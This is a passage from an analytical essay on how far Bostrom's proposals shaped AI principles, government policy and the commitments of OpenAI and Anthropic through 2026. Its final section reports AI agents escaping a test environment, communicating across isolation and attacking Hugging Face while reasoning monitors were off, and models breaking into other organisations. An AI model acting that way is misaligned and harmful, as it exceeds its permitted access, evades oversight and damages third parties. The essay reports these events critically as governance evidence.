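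AI companies often defend their frontier work by arguing that they have to build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this if the aim is to align a particular system, but he thinks the work is also likely to be destabilising because it leads to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned. He points out that small teams can often outperform a frontier system a few years after a huge company has built it. Even if the company has made its own model safe, it can't do the same for the model that a hostile government or a careless start-up builds next.

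Funders need not avoid all safety research that has commercial uses, but companies already have a reason to pay for it because it makes their products better. Philanthropists and governments would therefore usually gain more of a head start by funding what companies neglect, such as tests for dangerous behaviour that customers would never notice, or defences for people who don't use the product. Stafford and colleagues' work on risk compensation suggests also checking whether developers would respond to the new safety method by taking bigger risks.

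### Giving defenders a head start

Some funding for protective technology now carries Buterin's label. In its introduction to an interview with him, 80,000 Hours advertised a programme at Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies. The programme's announcement was titled "Introducing def/acc at EF". The label is distinctive enough to show Buterin's influence and perhaps, indirectly, Bostrom's. Nielsen had wondered what a venture capital fund devoted to differential development could achieve. Such investors are limited by the weakness he identified in markets, because a start-up needs customers, and the most neglected defences protect people who are not paying for them.

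Governments can fund more of this work. Sandberg gives the example of Safe Genes, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, which funds ways to control, block and reverse gene editing. This is differential development in practice, but ordinary concern about accidents and biological weapons is enough to explain why a defence agency would fund it.

In computer security, defenders can gain a head start by getting access to a technology before attackers do. An AI system that finds software flaws can help both sides, since defenders can repair the flaws and attackers can exploit them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the release of the strongest cyber capabilities of their models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Such restrictions can give selected defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Bostrom's examples mostly compare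 two technologies, but here a developer can give defenders a head start by controlling who gets a single technology first.

Security researchers had a similar custom long before these models. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. A company that knew this custom could restrict a release without having heard of Bostrom, so the resemblance is weak evidence that his book had any effect.

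Early access also raises Buterin's objection about power, because somebody has to choose which defenders get it. Large technology companies and governments are the obvious candidates, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software could easily be left out. The advantage is also temporary, so it protects people only if the repairs reach their computers before other developers build systems that can find the same flaws.

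## Government documents and counts of AI principles

Bostrom hoped that responsible organisations would adopt the common good principle voluntarily, and that governments would eventually write it into law and treaties. From about 2016, ministries, companies, professional bodies and charities published dozens of sets of AI principles in which it might have appeared. Several groups of researchers began to count what these documents contained.

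The best-known count, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), covers 84 documents found through four online lists of guidelines, six Google searches, and references in the documents themselves. One researcher labelled every relevant passage, using 3,457 labels. Two researchers then sorted the 1,180 labels that concerned ethical principles, which yielded 11 principles. Transparency appeared most often, in 73 documents. Beneficence, or doing good, appeared in 41.

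For *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Hagendorff chose 21 guidelines he considered important internationally. He counted an issue only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, unless the whole guideline was very short. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 documents under eight themes. For *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 principles. They divided the reading among the team, coded the documents by hand, and had one person check the results.

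The ideas closest to Bostrom's fell under these headings:

| Documents reviewed | Benefit to all | Cooperation | Races | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (2019) | "Beneficence": 41 documents | No heading | No heading | No heading |
| 21 (2019) | "Common good, sustainability, well-being": 15 documents | No heading | One heading with military and dual use: 7 documents | Reported as absent |
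| 36 (2020) | "Promotion of human values": 69% | Part of "professional responsibility" | No heading | No heading |
| 200 (2023) | One heading with avoiding harm | One heading with fair competition and open source | No heading | Only long-term concerns: 2% |

None of the four reviews has a heading for any of Bostrom's three proposals, and the nearest headings are much broader. Jobin and colleagues put "common good" under beneficence, along with well-being and peace. Documents under that heading variously promise benefits to "everyone", society, the planet or "all sentient creatures", and companies tend to mention their customers. The review cites only eight documents for benefits to "humanity", Bostrom's own word. These include the OpenAI charter but not the Asilomar Principles, where principles 15 and 23 both refer to benefiting all humanity, so the true number is at least nine.

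The wording can be more informative than the totals. Jobin and colleagues cite three documents for the aim of benefiting "as many people as possible": the Asilomar Principles, a list by an international federation of unions, and the founding tenets of the Partnership on AI. The Partnership published its tenets in 2016, before the Asilomar conference, so the phrase in Asilomar principle 14 may come from them. A count of documents that favour shared benefits would not distinguish this phrase from Bostrom's sentence in principle 23.

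Cooperation causes a similar difficulty. In discussing harm prevention, Jobin and colleagues cite four documents that recommend cooperation across disciplines and stakeholders, but a hospital that consults patients also cooperates in this sense. Corrêa and colleagues put cooperation, fair competition and open source in one category, so a document recommending that companies compete fairly counts the same as one recommending that they not race. Open source also counts, although Bostrom thought that sharing code could make a race closer when advanced AI was near.

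Corrêa and colleagues classed 2 per cent of their documents as concerned only with the long term, 47 per cent as short-term and 52 per cent as mixed. The percentages they give are consistent with just three long-term documents, two from academic institutions and one from a non-profit. But the mixed category covers existential risk together with job losses, autonomous weapons and environmental damage, so the share of documents that discuss superintelligence could be anywhere between about 2 per cent and just over half.

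### What the counts overlooked

Hagendorff was struck that none of the 21 guidelines he reviewed discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats". He cited *Superintelligence* as one of the places where people did discuss it. He suggested that most of the guidelines came from people with a computer science background, and that "real" experts generally regarded strong AI as absurd.

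He was wrong about his own sample, because at least four of the 21 documents address the subject. Asilomar principle 21 is about catastrophic and existential risks, and the OpenAI charter is entirely about AGI. The White House report of October 2016 discusses machines that might escape human control, and the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The paragraph rule does not explain the omission, because three of the four have fewer than 800 words and the White House report gives the subject several paragraphs.

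His heading for races, by contrast, is too broad. It covers "dual-use problem, military, AI arms race", and seven of the 21 guidelines qualify, including Google's, which at the time ruled out weapons. The OpenAI charter does not qualify, although it contains the stop-and-assist clause, and the Beijing principles do not either, although they call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The count is therefore a poor measure of concern about Bostrom's race dynamic, because it mostly reflects policies on weapons and misuse and omits two of the clearest statements about racing in the sample.

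Reviewers may also exclude the most important evidence for tracing influence. Hagendorff left out a book by the philosopher Paula Boddington, which FLI had funded, because he thought it merely repeated the Asilomar Principles. This was sensible for comparing different guidelines, but someone studying uptake needs to find such repetition. He did count three successive reports from the AI Now Institute and two versions of one IEEE document, which gives frequent publishers extra weight.

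Jobin and colleagues' review and Hagendorff's both include *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which FHI helped to write, alongside the Asilomar Principles and the OpenAI charter. Bostrom's colleagues wrote some of the documents in these samples, which partly explains any agreement with him.

Very few of the documents predate Superintelligence, which makes a before-and-after comparison difficult. Of those that Jobin and colleagues found, 88 per cent came out after 2016, and Corrêa and colleagues date nearly two-thirds of theirs to 2017–2019. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that attention shifted between principles because of events such as the discovery of racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, a death caused by an Uber self-driving car, and the misuse of personal data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. These events would have produced demands for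 AI principles even if Bostrom had never written about superintelligence.

Larger samples and automatic coding do not remove these problems. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a language model's classifications of 684 American federal documents to compare how much attention different sectors of the economy receive. It counts a minor document as much as a major executive action, which it acknowledges as a limitation. The weighting could matter more than the count for Bostrom's proposals, since a single treaty requiring AI developers to share their profits would be more important than several hundred declarations in favour of the common good.

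A principle may not affect decisions even when a document reproduces it accurately. Hagendorff describes an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers decided what to do in 11 ethically difficult situations. Some of them first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery. Their answers did not differ significantly from the others' in any of the situations. The experiment concerned ordinary software, and reading a code once is a much weaker influence than working under a charter for years. But the result is a reason not to treat a principle's presence in a document as evidence that it changed a decision.

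### What AGI projects say they want

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, counted AGI projects instead of documents. His 2017 survey identified 45 active projects, and a 2020 update, written with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, identified 72. He relied on what the projects had published about themselves. The projects' stated goals were mostly to benefit humanity or advance knowledge, and few had military connections.

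These stated goals are weak evidence that the common good principle was widely accepted. Announcing a humanitarian goal takes little effort, and in 2017 most of the projects were not visibly active on AGI safety. Several of the projects, including DeepMind, were also older than the book. The surveys therefore show that people building AGI commonly described their aims in terms Bostrom would approve of, but not that he had persuaded them to.

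### The White House sets superintelligence aside

In October 2016, the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report written by a committee of officials. The committee described how machines might design ever more intelligent machines until people lost control of them. It did not dismiss this as impossible, but it expected general AI to be at least decades away and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

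The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, held that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not fears about superintelligent AI were justified. It recommended dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and funding research into later ones. A companion plan for federal research, published the same month, included work on keeping self-improving systems safe. This matches one half of Bostrom's proposal for differential technological development, which is to speed up protective work.

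The committee's argument does not apply to Bostrom's advice to commit early to sharing the benefits. A government has little reason to make that commitment unless it takes superintelligence seriously. If such AI really was decades away in 2016, Bostrom would have considered that the best time to negotiate.

### Two British committees

Researchers from Bostrom's institute, FHI, gave evidence to parliamentary committees in Britain. One of them, Owen Cotton-Barratt, appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in March 2016. The committee's report that October, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, recommended a standing commission on AI, which should work on "establishing principles to govern the development and application" of the technology. Such a commission could have discussed Bostrom's proposals, but the recommendation does not include any of them.

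Bostrom testified to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October 2017. The committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018 and suggested five principles for a code of conduct. The first was to develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity".

This sentence is the closest either committee came to Bostrom's common good principle, and the timing makes influence possible. The peers had heard him six months earlier, and principle 23 of the Asilomar list, headed "Common Good", was already public. But their sentence covers AI of every kind, does not mention superintelligence, and omits the distinctive clause about widely shared ethical ideals. "The common good" is also a very old political phrase, which the peers would have known without Bostrom.

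### Oxford's case for its own influence

The fullest argument that Bostrom affected policy is *AI*, a case study that his former employer, the University of Oxford, submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. In this national exercise, Britain's funding bodies grade university research. Effects outside academia made up 25 per cent of the grade, and the grades help to determine how about £2 billion of public money is divided each year. The rules required corroboration, so the case study is worth considering, but Oxford stood to gain from a good grade and therefore had a reason to describe every connection generously.

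According to the case study, *Superintelligence* sold more than 250,000 copies, appeared in 31 languages and "reached over 7,000,000 people". The last figure matches the combined view counts of Bostrom's TED talk, about 4.8 million on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some viewers must have watched it more than once or stopped early, and watching a talk about the dangers of AI doesn't show that someone read the book's advice on collaboration, which is in chapter 14.

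The University of Oxford claims that Cotton-Barratt's evidence informed the parliamentary proposal for a standing commission. It also says that the Lords committee, after hearing Bostrom and receiving written evidence from FHI, recommended more funding for PhD places in AI and asked funders to insist that applicants show awareness of how others might misuse their research. The recommendation on misuse has something in common with differential technological development, because it asks funders to think about harm before paying for a project. Funding more PhD places would, if anything, bring advanced AI sooner, which the book gives reasons to avoid.

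The case study does not mention the Lords' sentence about the common good and the benefit of humanity, which would have been a much better example, or Asilomar principle 23. I would not conclude much from its other omissions, because the university had only about 750 words to describe the impact and left out even the strongest textual evidence. They may still be some evidence that no government adopted one of Bostrom's proposals and credited him, since Oxford would hardly have left that out.

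The corroboration for the parliamentary claims is the committees' own reports, which can show who gave evidence and what the committees recommended, but not what they would have recommended without that evidence. A statement from a member or a clerk would have been more useful. The University of Oxford also credits Allan Dafoe with informing an all-party group of parliamentarians, which quoted him in October 2017 as saying that AI was both a national and an international issue. Many other witnesses could have made the same point. According to the case study, Dafoe's employment at Oxford began in September 2018, although he was already working with FHI while at Yale.

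The University of Oxford's evidence about companies has a similar weakness. Bostrom spoke at DeepMind in September 2014, to Bank of England staff in 2016, and at the World Intelligence Congress in China in 2017. Oxford says that such engagement "contributed to these institutions' emerging policies regarding ethical AI", but the websites and news items it lists document only some of the contacts.

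The one definite commitment came from OpenAI, which promised to adopt several recommendations from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers can make claims that outsiders can check. The case study attributes part of that report to FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage". But Brundage had left FHI in August 2018, according to the case study's list of staff, and was working for OpenAI when the report came out. OpenAI had also led the work, so it was promising to follow its own report, to which people at Oxford had contributed. This is poor evidence of outside influence, but the subject is relevant to Bostrom's second proposal because verifiable claims would make collaboration between rivals easier.

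Oxford's case is much stronger on philanthropy, because it includes a funder's own account of what changed his mind. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy publicly named *Superintelligence* among the things that had convinced him that advanced AI was an important risk, and his organisation had committed about $115 million to the subject since 2015. One of its programme officers also told Oxford by email that Bostrom's work had "fed directly into their decision making".

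Even so, Karnofsky credited the book for its account of the danger, as Dafoe and Altman did. Much of the money paid for protective research, which serves one of Bostrom's strategic aims, but a donor who feared AI could have funded safety without reading chapter 14. The programme officer also singled out Bostrom's work on "astronomical waste", his 2003 argument about the enormous value of the long-term future. The University of Oxford quotes Open Philanthropy's praise without mentioning that the organisation had given FHI millions of pounds. A funder's good opinion of a project it has paid for still has some value, but the assessors should have known about the connection.

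In the case study, Oxford also describes the 2020 report on the windfall clause as extending one of the economic ideas in *Superintelligence*, which is correct and well documented. However, it lists the report under research and does not claim that any company or government had adopted the clause.

### California, the OECD and Beijing

In 2018, California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the 23 Asilomar Principles, including number 23, which is Bostrom's sentence. The lawmakers may not have known that it was his. A later Californian resolution reprints all the principles, but it presents them as the result of collaboration at the conference and does not credit anyone with particular sentences.

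The common good principle therefore took the path Bostrom had imagined, from a book to a voluntary list and then to a public authority. It did not become binding, because resolutions of this kind express the legislature's opinion and put no duties on companies. The lawmakers also endorsed the whole list, most of which concerns AI in general, so their vote is weak evidence that they had thought about superintelligence.

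Two sets of principles followed in May 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI that 42 countries initially supported. It calls for AI that benefits "people and the planet", reduces inequality and remains safe, and for governments to cooperate on standards. It deals throughout with AI that already existed or was close to existing, and does not address superintelligence or races between developers. Ordinary economic policy is enough to explain the parts about growth and inequality.

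The Beijing AI Principles come much closer to Bostrom's proposals. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued them with leading Chinese universities and companies. The principles call for developers to "benefit all mankind", for the gains from AI to be shared as widely as possible, and for cooperation across organisations and regions to avoid a malicious race. They also encourage continuing research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence, under the heading of long-term planning, but do not propose slowing anything down.

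No phrase in the Beijing principles is distinctive enough to show where their ideas came from. The Asilomar list is a likely route, because Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who helped lead the drafting, had already built a database for comparing published AI principles. Corrêa and colleagues later used the same database as one of their two main sources. Bostrom had also spoken in China two years before the Beijing principles. Documents like these rarely cite books, so the absence of his name is not evidence either way.

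The Beijing principles may have had a limited audience in China. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* reports on 110 Chinese academic works that referred to guidelines when discussing AI ethics. Chinese scholars were more familiar with a separate set of governance principles from the Chinese government, which 21 of the works mentioned. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, appeared in 37 works, more than either set of principles.

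### From Bletchley to the White House accord

In November 2023 the British government invited ministers and AI companies to Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration said that developers should make AI safe "for the good of all" and warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because people failed to control them. In 2016, American officials had thought such concerns should have little effect on policy.

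The declaration commits governments to identify risks together and cooperate on safety research. These commitments overlap with two of the benefits Bostrom expected from collaboration: more investment in safety and more sharing of ideas about it. But the governments did not promise to restrain their own companies or each other, and the declaration refers to "frontier AI", not superintelligence. By then, the release of ChatGPT and public warnings from prominent AI researchers had also given ministers more recent reasons for concern than Bostrom's 2014 book.

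The Bletchley meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. In the second edition, from February 2026, the experts warn that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, which is essentially Bostrom's race dynamic. They also discuss ways to make society more resilient, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, the kind of defence that supporters of differential technological development want ready early. The review assesses evidence for governments but does not recommend particular policies, so a country could accept its account of competitive pressure and still go on competing.

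By the autumn of 2026, governments had started using the word "superintelligence". After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement referred to the dialogue as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

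The name is weak evidence of Bostrom's influence, since AI companies were routinely using the word "superintelligence" by then and Meta had named a laboratory after it. The arrangement has more in common with his proposals. He feared that a country might attack a rival that was pulling ahead, and a channel for communicating about incidents could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. It could also let two governments that distrust each other start cooperating without agreeing on everything first. But Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for much the same purpose, and diplomats could have copied that. A dialogue also falls far short of a joint project, and neither government agreed to slow down or to share what its companies might earn.

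Four days after the announcement about China, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

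Outside auditors could make a race safer, because each company would have less reason to drop its own precautions if it could trust an auditor's report that the others were taking theirs. Both Bostrom and Dafoe had seen the need for such checks, and the accord addresses them more directly than any earlier government document. Whether it works will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, whom they are allowed to tell, and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

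The document does much less to advance the rest of Bostrom's advice. Trump promised on the same day never to "stifle" AI, so the White House was not offering to delay dangerous capabilities until better defences were ready. Some company leaders, however, had recently called for a slower pace. The three measures also concern how a company supervises itself, so a signatory could pass every audit and still build superintelligence before anyone else and keep all the profits.

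## What the laboratories did when the commitments were tested

When AGI seems far off and a laboratory expects to lose the race anyway, it gives up little by promising to step aside. By 2026 neither was true of OpenAI. Investors valued it and Anthropic at roughly $800 billion each, and models from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers. The two companies' actions under these conditions are better evidence of how far they had adopted Bostrom's proposals than their written commitments, because keeping a commitment by then meant giving up something valuable.

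There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the stop-and-assist clause. The most similar event, over a weekend in November 2023, probably had a different cause.

### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By the end of that weekend, the directors had discussed merging with Anthropic and having Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. Ilya Sutskever, then a board member, described the talks under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), and Reuters reported that he confirmed them at the trial in May 2026.

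Who proposed the merger is less clear. *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, published by The Information, cites an anonymous source who said that the board had approached Dario Amodei, hoping to persuade him to replace Altman, and that he quickly declined. Sutskever did not know whether the director Helen Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He remembered a call in which Amodei and his sister Daniela, another Anthropic founder, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, which he could not specify. The talks ended almost at once.

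Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner disputed his account on social media, according to Marketing AI Institute. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, which repeats a report by The Verge, quotes her calling Amodei's appointment "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

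A merger would have fitted one reading of the clause. In its 2019 draft announcement, OpenAI had taken the charter to mean that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation. In the 2013 race model, a merger also leaves one fewer team that might cut corners. But the clause applies when a rival comes close to AGI, and nobody in these accounts estimates how close Anthropic was. The directors had just removed their chief executive and needed a replacement. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he opposed the merger, he answered, "I just didn't want to". He did not mention the charter when he described the talks.

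Another exchange from the same days is closer to the spirit of the clause. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

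### Has a rival met the trigger?

By the spring of 2026, it was reasonable to argue that OpenAI should step aside. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose, and it had caught up with OpenAI in value. OpenAI's directors had once considered putting Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, so they presumably did not think them reckless. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, 21 months later. If Anthropic was level with OpenAI, it could presumably expect similar progress, and the charter's typical trigger for stepping aside is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

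The argument fits poorly with the wording of the clause. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and automating much of AI research alongside human researchers falls short of that. Someone who expects such automation to lead quickly to AGI can answer that the difference is a matter of months, but that assumption is not in the clause.

The rival must also come close to AGI "before we do". If OpenAI and Anthropic each have a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, both pass the threshold, but neither is close before the other. "Success" may instead mean building AGI first. If there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and four laboratories are equally likely to be first, each has a 20 per cent chance of success, so none meets the trigger although AGI is probably imminent. On either reading,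 the clause suits a race with one clear leader. It would hardly ever apply to close races, which are the most dangerous ones in the 2013 model.

Even a rival's clear lead would not trigger the commitment automatically. The charter states only what a typical triggering condition "might be" and leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so the other project would also have to agree to terms.

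The charter does not define "value-aligned" or name anyone to judge it. Since OpenAI made the promise, the decision presumably falls to its directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that all but one of the non-profit's directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to oversee. Most of the people who would decide whether a competitor deserves help are therefore also responsible for competing with it.

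Events in February 2026 show how much discretion OpenAI's directors would have in judging whether a rival is "safety-conscious". Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted use of its AI for military purposes, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War, and some users boycotted ChatGPT because they thought Anthropic had behaved better. But four days before OpenAI's deal, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause dangerous development. A director could in good faith have cited the refusal as evidence that Anthropic was safety-conscious, or the dropped promise as evidence that it was not.

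I don't think the commitment's wording supports the argument that its trigger had been met. But this is a weak defence of OpenAI, because the wording leaves nearly every judgement to OpenAI.

### Altman's new principles

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published Altman's *Our principles* (2026), a new statement of its aims. Its five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais (2026) compared them with OpenAI's charter in the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, and reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project.

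| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | The same |
| Power | No uses that "unduly concentrate power" | No consolidation "in the hands of the few"; democratic processes for key decisions |
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist | Nothing |
| Serious unsolved problems | Do the research and spread it | Collaborate at times "before proceeding further" |
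| Fiduciary duty | Primarily to humanity | Nothing |
| Technical leadership | OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge" | No such rule, but "huge amounts of compute" |
| Changes of principle | Nothing | OpenAI will explain when, how and why |

The nearest replacement for the stop-and-assist clause is Altman's sentence that OpenAI expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious problems of alignment, safety or society. This improves on the clause in one way, since it could apply to a leading laboratory as easily as to one that is behind, and it also covers governments. But it is a forecast. Altman does not commit the company to anything or give a condition that an outsider could check.

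The new principles also return to the founders' 2015 aim of spreading AI itself, not only its benefits. Altman's goal in 2026 is "to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and his June plan with Jakub Pachocki promises everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Desmarais quotes Altman's explanation from a blog post earlier that April, in which he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. This reason for changing course concerns who holds power. Bostrom's common good principle would allow a single project to keep control as long as everyone gained, but Altman says he wants to avoid that kind of control.

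Subscribers can use OpenAI's AI, but they have no control over how the company trains the next one. Altman partly concedes this when he writes that laboratories should not make the key decisions alone, but he doesn't explain which decisions OpenAI would hand over, or to whom.

Altman moves the responsibility for sharing AI profits away from OpenAI. He writes that governments may need to consider "new economic models" and that OpenAI has to build enough infrastructure to make AI cheap. A windfall clause would have obliged the company itself to share its profits. OpenAI had removed the cap on investors' returns six months before he wrote this.

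The passage on resilience comes closest to Bostrom's advice about protective technologies. Altman wants countermeasures that work against any pathogen, because AI may make new pathogens easier to create, and he wants OpenAI to use its models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He can imagine periods when users have to give up some freedom for resilience. In June he and Pachocki went further, with a fairly complete statement of differential technological development. They called for an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary, so that resilience, safety and alignment "can keep pace".

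The first goal of OpenAI's plan is to automate AI research. Altman and Pachocki say that alignment is too hard to solve without help from AI systems, and they expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. If so, the tool that speeds up safety work will also speed up other AI research, which Bostrom called technology coupling. Safety would get a head start only if OpenAI used its automated researchers mostly on safety, and the plan does not commit the company to any particular division of their work.

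### Does the charter still stand?

Desmarais treats the new principles as an update of the old ones. But Altman does not mention the charter in them, and in June 2026 OpenAI still had the charter on its website with the clause intact.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and the state agreed in exchange not to object. The fourth item commits the new for-profit company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), to publishing the charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission", so the company could not simply have taken it down. According to Not For Private Gain, the clause would have lapsed by default under OpenAI's original restructuring plan, so it survived because someone insisted on keeping it.

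OpenAI's charter survived in a weaker form. The forum post *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier company, under which the duty to the mission and the charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The 2025 agreement requires the company to publish the charter and describes the charter's purpose. It also lists the changes that need the non-profit's approval and those that require 21 days' notice to the Attorney General. Both lists include changing the company's stated mission, but neither includes amending the charter.

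A separate provision, which may matter more, requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore shareholders' interests. The directors could refuse to step aside for a rival because it would ruin investors if that decision counted as business strategy, but not if it counted as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

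The non-profit's safety committee can order the company to halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. The committee could use that power to enforce part of the commitment to "stop competing", but not the commitment to "start assisting". In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to the clause and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, due about a year after the restructuring, would be the natural place to answer.

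### Anthropic's condition about competitors

Anthropic's main commitment was to stop by itself, whatever other companies were doing, and it never promised to help a rival. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment when it took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a more flexible set of responses. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to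 Competitors", which remained in the July version, the fourth revision since February.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a collective action problem as the company's main reason. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible ones could take the lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a prediction in the policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

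Anthropic's new rule makes the company's caution depend on the size of its lead over competitors, much as in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The rule is less bleak than the model because Anthropic still promises to publish risk reports, and to submit some of them to outside reviewers, whether or not it is ahead.

Anthropic justified its response to the incentives of the race with much the same account that Bostrom had used to argue for changing them. Suppose three laboratories are within a month of one another and each will pause only if it has a significant lead. None of them has one, so none pauses, even if all three would prefer to. Each company's rule is sensible given the other two, but together they produce the result Bostrom feared. The laboratories could avoid this if each promised to pause if the others did, provided that each could check on the rest. Anthropic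 put recommendations for the whole industry at the front of version 3.0, but they are not binding.

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that Anthropic had presented its original commitment as unconditional. The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others adopted equivalent policies, it could have said so. I find this persuasive as a criticism of the original promise, though it doesn't show that the new policy is wrong. Competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when the promise required little of Anthropic. The company committed early, as Bostrom had advised, but withdrew the commitment 29 months later, when it had become clear what keeping it would involve.

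OpenAI's rules moved in a similar direction. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities, commits it to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level in certain fields. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain observes that the commitment to stop is missing from the second document, which is the one that can expose the company to penalties in California.

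### Pauses after the break-ins

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack followed. The systems that monitor the models' reasoning were not running during these tests. These events are consistent with a race, but they don't show that OpenAI was hurrying because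 of a rival.

After the attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, partly because its next model, Astra, seemed close to the critical level in cyber operations, at which its own framework required it to stop. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for this but criticizes it for restarting the run before updating the framework with safeguards for a model that dangerous.

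Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

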